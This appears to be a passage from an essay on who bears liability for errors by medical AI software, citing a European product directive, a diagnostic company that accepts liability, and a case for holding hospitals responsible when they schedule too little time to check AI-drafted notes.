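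Others can be held accountable along with the signer. The European directive makes the company liable to the patient for a defective product but leaves the doctor's duty of care in place. Digital Diagnostics goes further voluntarily, accepting liability for errors made by its software, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. AI Standard of Care's *Insurance coverage* offers this approach as a model for other companies. Accepting liability is easier for a product with one narrow task and a measured error rate than for a program that will write about anything.

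Courts could hold employers to a similar standard without a new law. If a doctor is sued over a note, her lawyer can ask the hospital for its schedule and compare the time it allowed for checking with the time a proper check takes. A hospital that allowed two minutes for a 15-minute check has in effect decided to use the notes without a full review, and should pay for the errors that such a review would have caught.
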